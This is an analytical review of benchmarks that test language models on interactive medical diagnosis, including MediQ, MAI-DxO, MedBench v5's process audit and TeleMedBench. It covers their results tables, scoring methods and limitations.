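A model can miss facts because it asks the wrong questions or because it doesn't ask any. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, studied the decision to ask. They gave models a multiple-choice question along with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and varied what else the models could get. These are the results for two models on the larger set of cases:

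| What the model has | Llama 3 70B (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and its options | 46.3 | 36.7 |
| Age, sex and main complaint | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| The same, and it may ask questions | 55.1 | 42.2 |
| The same, with the best confidence check | 60.9 | 50.2 |
| The whole case | 84.7 | 55.8 |

The models never asked for more information unless the prompt gave them the option, and even then they answered most cases without asking. Offering the option lowered accuracy by an average of 11.3% in relative terms across the models and both sets of cases, although the paper marks GPT-4 as an exception.

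Li and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's conversations to find out why asking questions lowered its accuracy, when it should have had at least as much information as before. Some of its questions had no answer in the patient's file, and it often repeated them. When the researchers removed the repeated questions and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 47.9%, which is higher than when it asked no questions. The questions had therefore produced useful facts, but the repetition and the dialogue format kept GPT-3.5 from using them.

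The confidence check determines whether the model asks another question or answers. Before each turn, the model explains what information is still missing and rates its confidence on a five-point scale. It does this three times and answers only if its average rating is high enough. More cautious settings led to more questions and higher accuracy.

The paper reports that its best system closed 51.2% of the gap between performance with only the main complaint and performance with the whole case, which roughly matches GPT-3.5's results. Llama 3 closed only about 9% of its gap, based on the figures in the table. It did much better than GPT-3.5 when given the complete case, but it was hardly any better at gathering that information through dialogue.

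Even so, MediQ doesn't completely separate the decision to ask from the quality of the questions. *ALFA* (2025) uses MediQ to study question quality by changing only the model that writes the questions. The parts that decide when to stop and what to answer stay the same, so differences in accuracy must come from the questions.

### What the answer options contribute

Llama 3 answered 46.3% of MediQ's questions correctly without any information about the patient, compared with 25% for random guessing. A question's wording and options evidently reveal a lot about the correct answer.

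CRAFT-MD shows how much accuracy can depend on the answer options. When GPT-4 had the full vignette, removing the options lowered its accuracy by 33 points, more than the 19 points it lost by moving from the vignette to dialogue. The conversation therefore explains only part of the drop from its exam score of 82.0% to its open-ended interactive score of 26.4%.

Multiple-choice questions also understate how much worse a model does in dialogue. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about a quarter from vignette to dialogue when it had answer options, and by almost half when it didn't. With options, a model that has only some of the facts can often still eliminate the three wrong diagnoses.

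Some of the drop without options comes from ambiguous cases, as medical experts found that some of the published vignettes fitted several diagnoses once the options were removed. But dermatologists scored 86% on the skin cases with options and 87% without, so removing the options doesn't have to lower scores much.

### What the simulated patient leaves out

A doctor model can ask the right question and still not get the answer. Each team checked its simulated patient, but they measured different things. In AI Hospital, at least 98% of the patient's replies were consistent with the record. The replies could still be incomplete, because the patient's instructions allow it to leave out important details, as real patients do.

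Johri and colleagues found that 94% of the simulated patient's replies were both relevant and complete. Incomplete replies usually came after the doctor model had asked several questions at once, so its questioning was partly responsible. When the vignette didn't cover a question, the patient sometimes denied having the symptom, and the researchers acknowledge that this may make models look worse than they are.

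To measure the effect of a reticent patient, researchers have to change only the patient. Luo, Jiang and Wu did this in MedDialBench, and scores fell about ten points when the patient withheld information. The patients in AI Hospital and CRAFT-MD were more cooperative, so withholding probably explains only a small part of the gap those studies found between whole cases and dialogue.

### Whether newer models still have the gap

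Newer models are much better at these tasks, but there is some evidence that the gap persists. In MAQuE, even the best of the doctor models shown earlier fell 16 points short of the accuracy reached with the full file. Since GPT-5 made the diagnosis both times, most of this difference probably comes from facts the doctor models didn't uncover.

An April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* suggests one reason. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), leading models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the diseases that could explain a patient's condition. The study didn't test dialogue, but a doctor needs such a list early to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

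### Microsoft's study in *Science*

Interactive tests don't always show models failing. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
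|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case and reveals only what the system specifically asks for.

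Unlike the examiner in AI Hospital, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, consistent with the rest of the case, when the published case doesn't mention a test. The researchers first had it reply "Not Available", but this implied that the request was off track and discouraged other sensible approaches. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

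MAI-DxO is an agent in which a single language model plays five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the others' work. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese press article, describes a patient from the *Science* study who had repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation that combined several factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's stomach bypass and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

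The system's design isn't the main reason for the high scores, however. The 2025 results include ordinary models with a short prompt:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, using o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |

MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, but OpenAI's o3 was almost as accurate without it, though at more than three times the cost. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) similarly reports that stronger underlying models explain much of the improvement in the *Science* study, where GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. The 29-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 on the same test also suggests that some of the failures in AI Hospital and CRAFT-MD were specific to models of that period.

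GPT-4 ordered too few tests in AI Hospital, whereas o3 spent more than twice as much as the physicians. Counting tests matters because a model scored only on its diagnosis could do well by ordering almost everything, which would be expensive and sometimes harmful for real patients.

The comparison with physicians, 83% against 36%, is less decisive than it looks. The physicians were generalists working alone, and in practice specialists or teams would handle cases this hard. The cases were also published between 2017 and 2025, so the newest models may have seen some of them in training. In 2025, the researchers reduced this risk by keeping the 56 most recent cases for a final test, but this helps less as newer models train on later text.

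The gatekeeper also makes the history easier to obtain than in a clinic. It answers in clinical language, and Nori and colleagues compare the task to extracting information from a medical record. The study is therefore strong evidence that a model can choose useful questions and tests, but much weaker evidence that it can interview a frightened or forgetful patient. The published comparisons also don't include the same models working from the complete cases, so they don't measure how much the step-by-step format still reduces accuracy.

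Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

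## MedBench v5: missing, delayed and contradictory information

The Shanghai laboratory released MedBench v5 in June 2026 in an attempt to move beyond static question answering. Ding and colleagues criticise benchmarks that give a model the complete case and score only its final answer. Their main addition is a process audit, which presents a case over several turns, with some information missing, delayed or contradictory, and examines the model's reasoning throughout.

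The audit can detect failures that an exam question can't, such as settling on a diagnosis before the test results arrive. But the user's messages appear to be fixed in advance, so the model's questions don't change the information it receives. Some of the most striking results also come from very few cases.

Shanghai's health and cyberspace authorities have designated MedBench for preliminary technical assessments of medical AI applications, according to 第一财经's *中文医疗大模型评测基准MedBench升级至5.0版本* (2026), so its results may matter outside research.

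### Three tracks and four tool environments

MedBench v5 has 63 tasks. The text, multimodal and agent tracks contain 59 of them, and the other four are new environments where the model must use tools to complete a job. The table leaves out small and specialised medical models.

| Part | Tasks | Models | Range of scores (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text track | 36 | 9 | 65.9–69.2 |
| Multimodal track | 12 | 9 | 35.1–51.7 |
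| Agent track | 11 | 9 | 92.4–96.7 |
| DataAgent: find patients' results in databases | 1 | 4 | 79.3–82.7 |
| RAGAgent: search a medical knowledge base and cite sources | 1 | 4 | 86.3–94.3 |
| DeepResearch: write a report from the medical literature | 1 | 4 | 41.2–66.9 |
| SafetyAgent: resist attacks and harmful requests | 1 | 4 | 60.7–96.0 |

Only about three points separate the first and ninth models on the text track, and the agent track leaves them little room to improve. Ranking first on either track is therefore weak evidence that a model is better than its rivals, though companies still advertise it. In July 2026, the Chinese company Unisound announced that its medical model had topped both, according to 中金在线's *云知声U2-med系列模型再夺 MedBench 5.0 双冠！以顶尖AI筑基智能向善* (2026).

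The models' scores differ more on single datasets than their averages do. On multiple-choice diagnosis, Qwen3.7-Max scored 45 and GPT-5.5 scored 21. On choosing the right hospital department, the small model MedGemma 1.5 scored 82.5, higher than all nine large models.

Scores vary more on the multimodal track. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 scored about 1 out of 100 for reading the text in images of medical reports, while the other seven large models scored between 58 and 68. The two models may not have received the images in a usable form, which would explain part of the variation.

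The tool environments are a bigger change. In DataAgent, the model writes database queries over three to five rounds, and the information it receives depends on those queries. This makes the evaluation interactive, with a database in place of a patient. DeepResearch and SafetyAgent also separate the models much better than the agent track does. Kimi K2.6, for instance, came second on the agent track with 96.5 but scored only 41.2 on DeepResearch. Ding and colleagues warn against treating a high agent-track score as proof of complete reliability.

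### How the process audit works

For the audit, Ding and colleagues drew five cases at random from each of 18 datasets with open-ended tasks. This gave 50 text cases, 15 multimodal cases and 25 agent cases. They then disrupted the flow of information in three ways:

- **Omission** removes key evidence, such as laboratory or imaging results.
- **Contradiction** adds a statement that conflicts with the rest of the case.
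- **Delay** holds back laboratory or imaging results until a later turn.

Each of the 90 cases has eight versions, which makes 720 scenarios. One version has no disruptions (the baseline), three have one disruption, three have two, and one has all three.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) also compares ordinary and disrupted versions of the same cases, including versions with contradictory information. Its timing test gives the model all the events at once in a jumbled order, whereas MedBench withholds evidence.

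An LLM judge reads each finished conversation, together with a record of what the researchers changed and what they expected a good model to do. It checks five points in the reasoning:

| Point | Rate | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information gaps | Gap detection | Listed gaps that the model noticed, divided by all listed gaps |
| Follow-up questions | Inquiry | Share of conversations needing follow-up in which the model asked a relevant question before concluding |
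| Contradictions | Contradiction detection | Listed contradictions that the model pointed out, divided by all listed contradictions |
| Diagnosis | Rational update | Justified revisions, divided by the occasions that called for one |
| Diagnosis | Premature closure | Share of conversations in which the model reached a firm conclusion before it had enough evidence |
| Final evidence | Evidence faithfulness | Facts behind the final answer that the case supports, divided by all the facts the answer relies on |

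Other rates count redundant questions, stubbornly held diagnoses and fabricated evidence.

The paper's example case is a 62-year-old woman with upper abdominal symptoms. Her record shows negative hepatitis markers, but an added sentence says she tested positive for hepatitis B. To show the arithmetic, suppose that her case also has the other two disruptions: her blood tests and ultrasound arrive late, and her endoscopy report is missing. Those two disruptions are invented for this example.

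| What the model does | Result |
|---|---|
| Notices that it lacks the blood tests and ultrasound, but not the endoscopy | Gap detection 2/3, or 0.67 |
| Overlooks the conflict about hepatitis | Contradiction detection 0/1, or 0 |
| Revises its diagnosis after the ultrasound, but not after the blood tests | Rational update 1/2, or 0.50 |
| Announces in its first reply that she has gallstones | Counts as premature closure |
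| Bases its final answer on five facts, four of them in the record | Evidence faithfulness 4/5, or 0.80 |

If the model settled on a diagnosis too early in five of 15 such conversations, its premature closure rate would be 0.33. The last row also shows why evidence faithfulness can stay high when the reasoning is poor. A model can support a hasty diagnosis with accurate facts, such as the woman's age and the site of her pain.

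### Omission combined with delay

Ding and colleagues ran the audit on three leading models in each track. They report that omission combined with delay did the most damage. These are the results for the 15 multimodal cases, from the baseline to that combination:

| Rate | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap detection | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.63 → 0.78 |
| Contradiction detection | 1.00 → 0.75 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.29 |
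| Rational update | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.73 → 0.85 |
| Premature closure (lower is better) | 0 → 0.33 | 0 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| Evidence faithfulness | 0.91 → 0.85 | 0.87 → 0.81 | 0.95 → 0.89 |

The paper says that all three models got worse at both detecting contradictions and updating the diagnosis. By these figures, the claim about updating is wrong for GPT-5.5, which made more of the justified revisions and settled on a diagnosis too early slightly less often.

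The rise in premature closure for the other two models is more convincing. If all 15 cases counted, Gemini closed too early in eight and Claude in five, while neither did so at baseline. When a contradiction was added to the omission and delay, Gemini did so only once and Claude never. Ding and colleagues suggest that an explicit contradiction can make a model more cautious, which seems plausible, since a visible conflict is a sign that the record can't be trusted. But with 15 cases, one conversation changes the rate by almost seven percentage points.

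Combining omission with delay did little harm on the text cases. The three models there (Claude, Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro) still detected at least 92% of the gaps, and none had a premature closure rate above 0.06. On the agent cases, omission alone caused more premature closure than omission with delay (0.42 versus 0.16 for Grok 4.20). The claim that the combination is the most harmful therefore depends heavily on the multimodal cases.

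The text results are encouraging compared with MediQ, where models from 2023 and 2024 answered most cases without asking anything. In MedBench's text cases, the newer models asked a relevant question before concluding in at least 98% of the conversations that needed one. The comparison isn't exact, because MediQ's multiple-choice format encourages an immediate answer. The judge also classed 17% to 20% of the newer models' questions under omission with delay as redundant or irrelevant.

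### Contradiction scores where nobody planted a contradiction

GPT-5.5's contradiction detection rate fell from 1.00 to 0.29, although Ding and colleagues added no contradiction to either version. Their rules exclude cases with no listed contradiction from the rate, to avoid dividing by zero. The published figures must therefore come from cases that contained a contradiction for some other reason, perhaps because the original record was inconsistent or late evidence conflicted with something the user had said earlier.

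The paper doesn't give the number of these cases. If each had one contradiction, 0.29 could mean two out of seven or four out of 14. The baseline score of 1.00 could come from a single case. The two scores may also come from different cases, so the disruptions didn't necessarily cause the difference.

These figures can be unstable. On the text track, Claude's contradiction detection score was 0 at the baseline and 1.00 when evidence was omitted, delayed or both. Claude is unlikely to miss every contradiction in a complete record and then find every one when evidence is missing, so the baseline score probably depends on one or two cases.

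A better test is to look only at the four versions with a planted contradiction, which give 36 results across three models and three tracks. In 35 of them, the model found at least 88% of the contradictions. The exception is GPT-5.5 on the multimodal cases with a contradiction and no other disruption, where it found 73%. It found between 93% and 100% when omission, delay or both accompanied the contradiction.

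So the leading models were generally good at spotting the planted contradictions. The conclusion that contradiction detection is especially sensitive to disruption rests mostly on versions with no planted contradictions. The planted ones may also have been fairly easy to spot, since a positive and a negative result for the same infection conflict more obviously than, say, a patient's report that she takes her tablets every day and a prescription she hasn't renewed for months.

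### Invented facts that stay in the conversation

The audit also tracks unsupported claims from turn to turn. After each reply, the judge lists the model's factual claims and compares them with the information released so far. If the model invents a history of gallstones for the 62-year-old woman, the judge records the invention and whether the model later repeats it, uses it as a premise for new reasoning, or includes it in the evidence for the final diagnosis. The judge also records whether the model responds to a contradiction by withdrawing the claim or by inventing an explanation for the conflict.

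Ding and colleagues compute eight ratios from these records. The table shows two of them, averaged over the three models in each track: the share of non-numerical factual claims that had no support, and the share of invented claims that reappeared in later turns.

| Track | Unsupported claims, baseline → omission with delay | Invented claims that reappeared, baseline → omission with delay |
|---|---|---|
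| Text | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.14 → 0.24 |
| Multimodal | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.09 → 0.36 |
| Agent | 0.17 → 0.18 | 0.24 → 0.38 |

When evidence was missing and delayed, the models made up only slightly more information, but they stuck to what they had made up much more. A test that scores each answer separately would not detect this persistence. The pattern held for all three models in all three tracks, so it is more consistent than the result for contradictions.

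Delaying information may spread a case over more turns, giving an invented claim more chances to reappear. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because omitting information alone also increased persistence for every model in every track.

The text results don't fit well with Ding and colleagues' main explanation for why invented claims persist, which is that the models fail to notice contradictions and revise their beliefs. All three models scored 1.00 on contradiction detection under omission with delay, yet their invented claims persisted more than at the baseline. Their rational update rates also hardly changed, with one rising by a point and the others falling by one and five points.

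The news outlet 第一财经, citing the laboratory, reports that version 5.0 achieves "correction" of hallucinations in every dimension. The paper describes ways to measure hallucinations but no method for correcting them.

### Whether the patient ever answers

In the audit, the model appears to see its own earlier replies. Using the same notation as for CMB-Clin, its input at turn *t* would be

u<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>1</sub> + … + u<sub>t−1</sub> + y<sub>t−1</sub> + u<sub>t</sub>

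where each u is a message from the user and each y is the model's own reply. CMB-Clin puts the textbook's answers in place of the y's. Here a wrong diagnosis stays in the conversation, and the audit can measure its effect on later reasoning. This is a real improvement.

The user's messages depend only on the case and the disruption. Ding and colleagues convert each case into a sequence of user messages, with case-specific rules for what information to reveal at each turn. They don't describe a simulated patient or any other way for the model's reply to change the next message, so as far as the method section shows, the user never responds to the model's questions.

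Suppose the woman with a fever and cough were one of the cases, and the second message contained her X-ray result. A model that asked whether anyone at home was ill would get credit for a relevant question, but it would then receive the same message as a model that asked nothing. Neither would learn about her father's cough unless the script included it.

Fixed messages could also distort the score for follow-up questions, because the judge counts repeated questions as redundant. A doctor whose important question gets no answer should ask it again, but a model that does this in the audit could lose marks.

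The fixed script gives every model the same evidence at the same time, so differences between their scores can't come from the patient, as they can in tests like MedKGEval. But because the script is fixed, the audit can test whether a model recognises what information is missing, but not whether it can obtain it. Testing the second ability requires a patient who responds freely, like the ones in MedDialBench.

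The audit falls between static question answering and interactive evaluation, because information arrives in stages but the model has no influence over it. Most of the benchmark is still static, since the text track consists of exam questions, written cases and documents, including an extended version of CMB-Clin.

### How closely the automatic scores match human ratings

To check the automatic scoring, Ding and colleagues randomly sampled 440 answers from the open-ended datasets in the three tracks. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the reference answer. The rank correlation between these ratings and the automatic scores was only 0.26. After the researchers divided the automatic scores into five equal bands, Cohen's kappa was 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.43).

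Disagreement between the human raters can't explain most of this. The reliability of their combined ratings was 0.74, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. A scorer that always gave the true value could reach a correlation of roughly 0.86 with those ratings, the square root of 0.74.

For MedBench v4, Ding and colleagues had reported a kappa above 0.82. The two checks differed in almost every respect:

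| | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Correctness, professionalism, compliance and safety, and acceptability for clinical use | Agreement with the reference answer |
| Sample | About 20% of items, across all tasks | 440 answers to open-ended questions |
| Raters | A panel of 1,000 licensed medical professionals, with several for each item | Three annotators for each answer |
| What the ratings were compared with | The LLM judge's scores | The final automatic scores |
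| Type of kappa | Cohen's, with no weighting described | Cohen's, with partial credit for near misses |
| Result | Above 0.82 "on key tasks" | 0.32 overall |

Several of these differences would favour v4. Its raters and LLM judge followed the same rubric, which makes agreement more likely. In v5, most final scores for open-ended text answers combine an LLM judge's mark with recall of key points, while the raters used a separate scale. The v4 figure also covers only the key tasks.

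Pooling different datasets may have lowered the v5 agreement figures too. Scoring methods differ between tasks, which may partly explain why the large models scored much higher for writing teaching cases than for explaining medical terms. People rating both tasks on one scale might have found the answers equally good. The automatic scores could then rank answers sensibly within each dataset and still correlate poorly with human ratings across all of them. Agreement figures for each dataset would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the overall result.

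The fall from 0.82 to 0.32 is therefore not evidence that the scoring got worse. The v5 figure is still the better guide to how much to trust a MedBench score, because the paper gives the sample size and confidence interval and doesn't restrict the result to selected tasks. The v5 kappa is also low even though it gives partial credit for near misses, which usually raises agreement on a five-point scale.

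An LLM judge contributes to the scores on 29 of the 36 text datasets. Averaging over thousands of answers tends to cancel out its random errors, but not a systematic bias, such as one toward a particular style of answer. Even a small bias could therefore reorder nine models that lie within about three points of one another.

The human check also covered only these task scores. Ding and colleagues report no comparison between people's judgments and the LLM judge's decisions in the process audit. Those decisions are often harder than checking an answer against a reference, because experienced doctors might disagree about whether a model closed a case too early or had a good reason to revise its diagnosis.

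## TeleMedBench: complete online consultations

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, released *TeleMedBench* in November 2026. In this benchmark, the doctor model runs a whole consultation, from the first message to the final clinical note, with a simulated patient who answers its questions and raises concerns of their own. In MedBench v5's audit, by contrast, the user's messages seem to be fixed in advance.

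The best model in the main comparison passed 23.4% of the consultations. To pass one, a model has to meet as many as 16 criteria at once, including one about the format of its notes. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of medical ability on its own, but the separate scores it is based on are informative.

### The cases and the patient's agenda

The benchmark has 996 cases. The 579 public cases are in English, and Ant plans to release them. The other 417 are real Chinese online consultations with identifying details removed, and they will stay private.

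| Source | Cases | Basis for the patient's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 250 | A similar real Chinese consultation |
| *The BMJ* | 67 | A similar real Chinese consultation |
| MedEdPORTAL, a journal of teaching materials | 262 | Instructions for standardised patients |
| Chinese online consultations | 417 | What the patient did in that consultation |

Ant's researchers turned each case into a script with three main parts, including the clinical facts, which come from the original source, and a speaker profile. The profile covers who is talking, how much information they volunteer, how well they understand medical terms and whether they are distressed. In 31% of the public cases, the speaker is someone other than the patient, such as a parent or spouse.

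The third part is an agenda, an ordered list of things the patient will do, such as ask a question, reveal some history, send a photo or correct an earlier statement. Each item has a trigger. In one of the Chinese cases, a patient who has had kidney cancer surgery asks whether postponing a scan could delay finding a recurrence. If the doctor proposes more frequent CT scans, the patient starts to worry about radiation.

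Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the patient and brings up at most one new topic per message. If asked about a symptom that isn't in the script, the patient normally says it doesn't know. This avoids a problem with some earlier simulated patients, which denied any symptom missing from their file.

The agenda makes the patient more realistic, but it also makes history-taking easier, because the patient brings up whatever remains on the agenda before the conversation ends, including history that the doctor model never asked about. None of the 16 criteria measures how much of the history the model found out, so a model that fails to ask about something important loses marks only if its plan or advice suffers.

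### The doctor's twelve tools

The doctor model can use ten tools during the conversation and two after it.

| Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|
| Getting information | Read the short history the patient submitted beforehand; list the patient's documents; open a document |
| Assessing the patient | Request a self-examination; send a questionnaire; work out a clinical score; do a calculation |
| Arranging care | Order tests or medication; refer the patient to a clinic or hospital; schedule follow-up |
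| Closing the consultation | Write the clinical note; end the consultation |

Orders, referrals and follow-up plans stay on record, so the model has to cancel or change them if the plan changes. But ordering a test never produces a result, so Microsoft's evaluation of MAI-DxO is a better measure of whether a model can choose a test and use the result. TeleMedBench's software also doesn't check prescriptions against the patient's allergies or other drugs, though a hospital's system might.

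### A white patch on the tongue

The paper includes one full conversation, based on a *BMJ* case, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the doctor. A 45-year-old man writes that a white patch on his tongue has been growing for three months.

Before its first reply, Claude reads his submitted history and requests a self-examination, which returns nothing. It then orders a fungal test and a biopsy and refers him to an oral medicine clinic. It asks only afterwards whether the patch is hard or bleeding and whether he has a lump in his neck. He says no and sends a photo, which shows a lacy pattern of white lines.

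The man then mentions that a dentist diagnosed leukoplakia, a white patch that occasionally becomes cancerous, and prescribed an ointment. Claude tells him to stop using it for now and asks whether the dentist took a tissue sample. He has already had a biopsy, which showed findings typical of oral lichen planus, a chronic inflammation. Claude changes its diagnosis, cancels the new biopsy and later replaces the referral.

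A written case would probably have included the biopsy result from the start. The dialogue shows that Claude ordered a biopsy without checking whether the patient had already had one, and corrected the plan when the earlier biopsy came up.

The patient is less convincing, because he recalls "a band-like lymphocytic infiltrate along the lamina propria" from a report he doesn't have with him. Few real patients could do that. If he had remembered only that the result was "not cancer", Claude would have had a harder decision.

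### What a model has to do to pass

The criteria fall into three blocks. The last column shows how they might apply to the patient with kidney cancer.

| Block | Criteria | Kidney cancer case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decisions | Diagnosis, tests, medication, procedures, referral, follow-up | Whether the schedule of scans is medically sound |
| Consultation quality | Concerns addressed, accurate medical statements, no needless repeated questions, consistent advice, no invented patient facts, images read correctly | Whether the model responds to both worries and gives accurate information about radiation |
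| Tool use | Suitable use of tools, records that match the conversation, correctly formatted note, no tool errors | Whether it orders the scans it proposed and records the follow-up plan |

Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families drafted the reference answers for the clinical decisions. More than a dozen medical specialists then revised them, with at least two physicians on each case. An LLM judge rates each decision as accurate, acceptable or unacceptable, and either of the first two counts as a pass. Many criteria don't apply to every case, and a public case has about three clinical decisions to assess on average.

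Some criteria are lenient. A model fails the criterion on patient concerns only if it completely ignores one, so "keep monitoring it" would count as a response to the worry about radiation. This leniency may partly explain why consultation quality is usually the highest of the three block scores.

### What the all-must-pass rule does

A model passes a block only if it meets every criterion that applies, and it passes the consultation only if it passes all three blocks. If success in one block were unrelated to success in the others, the overall pass rate would be the product of the three block rates. For GPT-6-Astra, the highest-scoring model, that is

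0.302 × 0.870 × 0.879 = 0.231

or about 23%, very close to its actual score of 23.4%. The table makes the same calculation for other models on the public cases, using the original images where a case has any. The word in brackets is the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

| Model | Clinical decisions (%) | Consultation quality (%) | Tool use (%) | Product of all three (%) | Actual overall (%) | Product without tool use (%) |
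|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra (high) | 30.2 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 26.3 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 (max) | 33.5 | 87.1 | 67.0 | 19.5 | 21.1 | 29.2 |
| Gemini-4-Argon (high) | 38.1 | 86.3 | 57.3 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 32.9 |
| Claude-Fable-5.1 (high) | 37.5 | 84.3 | 30.1 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (high) | 41.6 | 78.9 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 32.8 |
| Claude-Opus-5 (max) | 41.7 | 78.2 | 12.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 32.6 |
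| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash (high) | 43.1 | 36.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 15.9 |

The last column is only an estimate, but it changes the ranking. Without tool use, GPT-6-Astra would fall behind every other model in the table except MiniMax, and Claude-Opus-5, which passed 4.0% of consultations overall, would be among the leaders.

The rule also lowers the scores within each block. GPT-6-Astra passed 67% of diagnoses, 60% of test plans, 52% of follow-up plans and 43% of medication plans. Across all six kinds of clinical decision, about 59% of its decisions passed, but it got every decision right in only 30.2% of cases. Nearly every model passed on medication less than half the time.

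### Clinical reliability or compliance with a format

Ant's researchers argue that the three blocks complement one another. A model can make a sound plan but ignore what worries the patient, or explain the plan well but never order the tests. Tool use is worth scoring because if the patient with kidney cancer leaves believing that a scan has been ordered when it hasn't, the consultation has failed, however good the advice was.

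These reasons apply less well to note format, the criterion that hurt Claude-Opus-5 most. Only 17% of its notes met the format rules, although 97% of its consultations had no tool errors and its records matched the conversation in 96%.

For this criterion, a judge checks whether each of the note's 18 fields contains the right kind of content in a suitable form. Small flaws don't matter, but one seriously wrong field fails the note and therefore the whole consultation. The judge doesn't consider whether the note is true or complete, so a note with every field blank would pass this criterion, although it would probably fail another.

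A badly organised note can do harm, for instance if the next doctor misses an allergy because it is in the wrong field. A hospital could probably fix many formatting errors with clearer instructions or a program that checks the note before saving it, but it can't fix a wrong diagnosis that way.

Removing the format criterion would raise Claude-Opus-5 from 4% to about 22% overall, if its other scores are roughly independent of one another. GPT-6-Astra would rise only to about 24%. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from the format of their notes.

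The overall score can be misleading. From Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, both at the max setting, the overall pass rate rose about fivefold, from 4.0% to 21.1%, even though the pass rate for clinical decisions fell from 41.7% to 33.5%. The share of correctly formatted notes rose from 17% to 86%, and consultation quality also improved.

The overall score measures whether a model can complete a consultation in Ant's software without help. That is useful for a company building such a service, but the block scores are a better guide to clinical reliability. TeleMedBench recommends reporting results by block instead of as a single claim about ability.

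### Results on the Chinese consultations

No model passed more than 25.0% of the Chinese consultations. The table shows 16 models at the high reasoning setting, covering all 12 model families in the study. In each cell, the first percentage is the result with the original images, and the second is the result with verified text from the images instead. The text-only test leaves out 22 of the 417 cases because they depend on a picture.

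| Model | Overall | Clinical decisions | Consultation quality | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20.4 / 24.3 | 35.0 / 32.5 | 80.6 / 90.0 | 69.9 / 82.9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 18.3 / 25.0 | 36.2 / 30.9 | 73.1 / 90.7 | 69.7 / 82.0 |
| HY-4 | 11.3 / 14.5 | 49.2 / 52.2 | 68.0 / 73.8 | 31.1 / 37.9 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 9.3 / 10.0 | 31.0 / 30.9 | 75.1 / 80.1 | 29.0 / 33.2 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 8.0 / 10.8 | 34.8 / 31.2 | 77.1 / 84.0 | 31.8 / 38.9 |
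| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 7.7 / 12.4 | 39.1 / 38.5 | 63.3 / 83.3 | 29.5 / 34.2 |
| Qwen4-Max | 6.7 / 7.6 | 30.2 / 32.4 | 78.2 / 84.1 | 19.7 / 22.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5.0 / 3.1 | 41.3 / 46.2 | 53.9 / 63.1 | 19.1 / 9.0 |
| Claude-Fable-5.1 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 38.6 / 33.5 | 60.4 / 83.0 | 9.8 / 11.7 |
| Grok-4.7 | 3.2 / 2.9 | 34.5 / 34.4 | 76.8 / 79.0 | 9.9 / 15.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2.8 / 5.6 | 36.5 / 39.0 | 50.6 / 66.0 | 12.8 / 18.2 |
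| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.9 / 5.4 | 38.1 / 39.3 | 55.8 / 72.2 | 10.9 / 15.8 |
| Step-5-Preview | 1.0 / 1.4 | 38.7 / 40.1 | 23.8 / 48.2 | 5.0 / 9.5 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 37.7 / 37.1 | 51.3 / 74.1 | 4.6 / 7.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.3 / 0.8 | 28.0 / 25.6 | 51.0 / 62.4 | 0.8 / 2.8 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.0 / 0.3 | 48.0 / 53.4 | 3.9 / 12.6 | 0.0 / 0.8 |

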